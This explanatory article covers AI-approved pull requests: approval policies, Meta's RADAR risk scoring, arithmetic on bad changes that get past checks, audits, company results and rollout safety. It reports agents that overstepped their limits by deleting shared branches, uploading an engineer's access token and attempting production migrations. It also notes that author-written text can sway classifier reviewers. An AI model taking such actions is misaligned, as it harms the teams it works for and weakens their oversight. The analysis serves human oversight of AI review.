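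The line `mode: observe` makes Approvals show what the policy would decide without enforcing it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) recommends a cautious start. A few weeks in this mode would let a team compare the policy's decisions with its reviewers'. The mode can still have side effects. *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* (ryanvale, 2026) points out that the check normally ends as "neutral", which GitHub treats as a pass, so a passing check doesn't mean anyone reviewed the code. Adding the file can also stop automatic reviews of pull requests whose files the policy covers. The `advisory` lines above prevent that.

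### Gaps in a permissive policy

A pull request's author can fill a seat without approving the change, so with `seats: 1`, nobody else has to look at it. With `seats: 0`, a bot's change can merge without any person seeing it. A rule that lets Claude approve changes doesn't start a review, so Claude may approve unreviewed code. The check blocks a merge only if the team makes it a requirement in GitHub.

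In *Claude Approvals*, Mawer (2026) criticises one of Anthropic's starter policies, under which almost any change needs only its author and a passing Claude review. Approvals always requires a person to approve changes to the policy itself and a short list of other files, but that list omits agents' instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and the folder that holds GitHub's CI workflows. The Claude Code team requires a person to approve changes to its own CI files, so customers who adopt the permissive policy unchanged get less protection than Anthropic gives itself.

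Classifiers add another weakness, because text written by a pull request's author can influence their answers. If the agent describes the retry as routine error handling, even without bad intent, a classifier may well put it in a low tier. Mawer would let classifiers add reviewers but never remove them. Wrongly removing a reviewer can let a fault through, which is worse than taking a few minutes of someone's time for an unneeded review.

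Under Mawer's rule, only facts such as the path and size can reduce human review, so many harmless edits in sensitive folders will wait for a person. To avoid this, the Claude Code team accepts more risk and lets its classifier set the number of approvers to zero outside the protected paths. Mawer's rule would delay few harmless edits at a company whose only sensitive folder is a small one for payments.

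Facts about a change, such as its size, can also mislead. Updating an outside library to a new version is a one-line diff, and many teams merge such updates automatically when the tests pass. Elastic, a search software company, did this and found that minor releases sometimes contained breaking changes. Some changed how a program runs without changing its interface, as happened when the coordination service ZooKeeper went from 3.8.3 to 3.8.4.

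### Meta's risk score

Risk scores grew out of code freezes, periods such as the holiday season when a company accepts no code changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes a less strict freeze in which only changes with a risk score above a threshold had to wait or get a manager's exception. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) reports a similar move away from blanket freezes at an unnamed large technology company.

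Meta's Diff Risk Score is a machine-learning model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example setting at which the model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Flagged changes would cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the others. But the other 40% of harmful changes score below the threshold, so a low score is not enough to approve a change.

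Meta therefore combines the score with other checks in a system called RADAR. A change that an agent wrote from one of Meta's runbooks (fixed instructions for one type of task) goes through these steps:

1. RADAR excludes open-source code, code subject to US rules on financial reporting, and code that requires additional reviews.
2. It checks the runbook's record over the past 60 days. The runbook must have caused no incidents, have few reverts and rejections, and have produced enough merged changes to judge.
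3. It compares the risk score with a threshold. For trusted runbooks, the safest 50% of changes qualify, and for others the safest 20%.
4. A language model reads the code. It must place every edit in a safe category, such as formatting or the removal of unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
5. The change merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

The default threshold admits only the safest 5% of changes written by people. It is stricter for people than for runbooks because each runbook does one narrow job and has a track record on that job. Meta also caps how many changes each runbook can merge in a day, which limits the damage a faulty runbook can do before someone notices.

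The payment retry shows why the exclusions come first. RADAR's safe categories include defensive programming, and a `try` and `except` around a network call looks like defensive programming. A language model could therefore approve the retry with high confidence, but a rule that excludes payment code would block it before the model reviewed it.

Amazon's Prime Video has a simpler model that uses only the diff. According to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), about 5% of the company's commits have caused incidents, but its freezes during live events block every commit. On data from 2024, 92.6% of the commits the model flagged were risky, and it found 78.8% of the risky ones. If 5% of the commits in those data were risky, as is usual, the model would flag about 4% of all commits, and the share of risky commits among the rest would fall from 5% to 1.1%. If the data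 contained more risky commits than usual, a larger share of the model's flags would be false in everyday use than in the test.

### The chance that an approved change is bad

The same arithmetic works for any check. Let *p* be the share of changes that are bad, *s* the share of bad changes that the check catches, and *f* the share of good changes that it wrongly rejects. The chance that a change that passed is bad is

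```
P(bad | passed) = p(1 - s) / [p(1 - s) + (1 - p)(1 - f)]
```

The top line counts the bad changes that get through, and the bottom line counts everything that gets through. Suppose that p = 0.2, s = 0.7 and f = 0.1. A fifth is a plausible starting point, since a Bloomberg team described in *Pomona* (2026) rejected 7 of an agent's 39 pull requests (18%), although a team can reject a change for reasons other than a fault. For 1,000 changes, the formula gives:

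| | Bad changes left | Good changes left | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After one check | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| After a second, independent check of the same quality | 18 | 648 | 2.7% |
| After a second check that catches only a fifth of what slipped through | 48 | 648 | 6.9% |

Two checks are independent if the second catches 70% of bad changes whether or not the first missed them. That is unlikely if one model does both reviews with the same information. In the last row, the second check stops 12 bad changes and sends back 72 good ones, which is worthwhile only if the faults are expensive. A team gains more from a second check that works differently. For example, a test that simulates a lost reply finds the double charge even if the reviewing model's assumptions about payments are wrong.

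Clinton estimated that Anthropic's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. This is a catch rate of the same kind, because those bugs had already passed the checks in place at the time. If the catch rate were a third instead of a fifth, the share of bad changes in the last row would be 5.8%. The rate for new bugs may be lower, because the estimate is based on bugs that were already known.

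Lowering *p* also helps. If a tier is limited to kinds of change that are bad 2% of the time, a single check with the same *s* and *f* leaves 0.7%, which is better than two independent checks on the full mix. This is the best argument for letting machines approve a narrow tier. However, the formula gives a misplaced button and a double charge equal weight, so a team also has to consider how much harm each kind of fault would do.

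### Auditing a random sample of approvals

A team doesn't know *p*, *s* or *f* in advance, but it can measure the result. It picks approved changes at random, has people examine them thoroughly and counts the bad ones. If a share *q* of all approved changes is bad, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a sample of 300, this chance drops to 5% when

```
(1 - q)^300 = 0.05,   so   q = 1 - 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099
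```

If the audit finds no bad changes in a sample of 300, the team can be 95% confident that the rate of bad changes is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the sample size. One bad change in the sample raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the true rate were 2.7%, as after two independent checks in the example, the audit would find about eight bad changes.

At half an hour each, 300 audits take 150 hours, or nearly four weeks of one engineer's time. That is manageable for a company that would otherwise have people review thousands of changes.

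The limit holds only for the mix of changes in the sample. If 20 of the 300 touched checkout and all 20 were fine, the fault rate for checkout changes could still be as high as 14%, so a team should sample its risky tiers separately. Anthropic has people review a risk-weighted sample, which contains more risky changes than a random one. This finds more faults per hour, but the team has to adjust for the weighting before it can estimate an overall rate.

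Auditors miss faults too. If they recognise only half of the bad changes, finding none in an audit of 300 changes puts the rate of bad changes below about 2%, not 1%. Planting faults helps because the team then knows which changes are bad and can count how many its checks stop. Clinton's security team tests new AI reviewers by trying to get malicious changes past them, and has people approve the reviewers' comments until the team trusts the reviewers.

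### The results that companies report

Most published results count reverts or incidents instead of audited changes. Besides the figures for Claude Code and Meta, there are accounts from the customer-service software company Intercom (*AI is approving our pull requests*), the messaging company Customer.io (Bates, *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*) and the language-learning company Duolingo (Deitke, 2026, *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI*). In every case, the figures come from the company that uses the system.

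| Where | Source | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Wang | From June to September, merges more than doubled and the share reverted fell by more than 40% |
| Meta | Adams and colleagues | Among 535,290 changes that RADAR reviewed, a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes |
| Intercom | Intercom | 19% of pull requests approved without a human reviewer; 35% less downtime from breaking code changes while deployments doubled |
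| Customer.io | Bates | No production incidents after 500 AI approvals; time to merge down from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes |
| Duolingo | Deitke | Time to merge down from 18 to 12 hours, with no increase in defect rates |

The number of reverts can rise even when the revert rate falls. If Claude Code's merges exactly doubled and the revert rate fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would rise by 20%. A team that used to revert 50 of 1,000 changes would now revert 60 of 2,000. Both of Wang's figures are minimums, so the actual number of reverts may have gone up or down. The revert rate is the right measure of the process, but the engineers on call have to deal with the total.

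The improvement isn't necessarily due to automated review, because other things changed at the same time. Anthropic describes Claude's review as one layer of a broader process. Agents may also have written better code in September than in June, or split their work into smaller changes. If the team counted soon after the end of September, the latest changes had less time to cause problems.

The revert rate leaves out many faults. A team records no revert when it fixes a bug with another change or switches off a flag, and the Claude Code team does both. If the shop merged the payment retry, customers would complain over the following weeks, an engineer would add an idempotency key, and the retry would never appear in the revert rate. The rate also excludes faults that nobody has noticed, and it includes some reverts that were only precautions.

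Intercom's 35% fall in downtime is closer to what customers experience. Deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. But the figure covers a nine-month drive to double productivity, and people still approved most of the changes. The approving agent also refuses large pull requests, so engineers have to split them into smaller changes, which are easier to test and undo whoever approves them.

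Intercom also reports that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend, compared with 5.39% of those written by people. This compares changes by who wrote them, not who approved them, and people may have kept the harder work for themselves. In a pilot of just over 100 AI-approved changes, Intercom reverted none. At a revert rate of 0.53%, 100 changes would go without a revert 59% of the time, so the pilot is weak evidence about the quality of the approvals. The 3/n rule gives upper limits of about 3% for the pilot's revert rate and about 0.6% for the incident rate across Customer.io's 500 approvals. These limits apply only to the kinds of change those systems were allowed to approve.

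Selection bias affects Meta's figures the most. RADAR approves the changes that already looked safest, so they would cause fewer incidents than the rest even if its review did nothing. A fair test would be to send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the outcomes. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random, but add that experts examined the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. The experts made this judgment in hindsight, but it is more relevant than the ratio.

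### What is lost when nobody reads the code

Critics also object that when a change merges unread, nobody learns anything about the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase. If an agent can't repair a failure, a person may have to fix it in code that no colleague has read. Critics such as paddo add that Anthropic's reviewers are all Claude, so they may share its blind spots.

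Intercom replies that the changes behind its past outages all had human approval, and that people under time pressure approve code after a glance. That is a fair point, but it doesn't count the faults that reviewers caught before they could cause outages. Intercom also holds the engineer who ships a change responsible for it. That engineer must watch the change go live and be ready to roll it back, and can ask for a human review at any time.

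There is some evidence that human review is already becoming less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that review comments on pull requests not marked as AI-written fell from 4.13 per thousand lines in January 2024 to 1.89 in May 2026. The same data imply that reviewers wrote about 70% more comments in total, but the amount of code nearly quadrupled. Some of the fall may be harmless, if automated tools now catch small problems before a person looks.

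So the realistic alternative to automatic approval is often a hurried human review. Automatically approving changes to help pages and formatting is easy to defend if reviewers spend the saved time on payment code, but much harder if the company lets the number of changes grow until they are as busy as before. Adams and colleagues consider the loss of shared knowledge acceptable at Meta for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they expect this could change as the system covers more.

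### Gradual release and rollback

Some bad changes will pass any set of checks, so a team also limits how many people each change can reach. Anthropic's employees try a change to Claude Code first. It then goes to users who have chosen the latest version, and later to those on the stable version.

Intercom releases much faster. Code reaches production 12 minutes after a merge on average, and according to Intercom's *The safety of speed*, the new version then replaces the old one process by process. Customers' first requests reach the new code within about two minutes, and nearly all machines have it within six. Six minutes is long enough to notice a crash, but the shop would take only about 200 orders in that time at its usual 35 a minute. The payment retry double-charges one order in 5,000, so the rollout would probably finish before it double-charged anyone.

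A slower release limits the harm but doesn't find rare faults any sooner. Suppose the shop gives the retry to 1% of customers for a day:

| Share of customers | Orders in a day | Expected double charges | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100% | 50,000 | 10 | Nearly 100% |

The choice of measurement matters as much as the pace of the release. Many automatic release systems monitor the error rate, and the retry lowers it because fewer customers see an error page. Such a system would register an improvement and widen the release despite the double charges. The shop should instead count orders with more than one successful charge. That number should always be zero, so a single case is enough to stop the release.

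The quickest way to undo a change is to turn off its feature flag, which returns customers to the old behaviour within seconds. Without a flag, the team has to revert the change and deploy again while the fault continues. Going back can fail if the new version has already stored data that the old one can't read, or if later changes depend on the new code. A team can test for this in staging by installing the new version, using it for a while and then restoring the old one.

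### When a change can't be undone

Restoring the old code doesn't undo what the new code has done outside the program, such as sending an email or deleting a record. Agents sometimes take such steps without being asked. Anthropic's internal log of cases in which its agents were overeager includes deleting branches from a shared repository, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempting migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database.

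For irreversible changes, a gradual release and a quick rollback are poor substitutes for evidence gathered beforehand. These changes belong in the strictest tier, however small the diff is. A pipeline can detect many of them from facts alone, such as a migration that drops a column or a plan that replaces a database. Often a team can also split the change so that the irreversible step comes last. To replace a column, it first adds the new one and fills both, then switches the program to the new column. It deletes the old column weeks later in a separate pull request, after checking that a backup can be restored.

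The payment retry is only partly reversible, since a refund may come too late if the second charge has overdrawn the customer's account. Even with the idempotency key, the shop should release the retry behind a flag and have someone from the payment team approve it. Before the first customer gets it, an engineer should write a query that lists every order with two charges, so the shop can return the money the same day.
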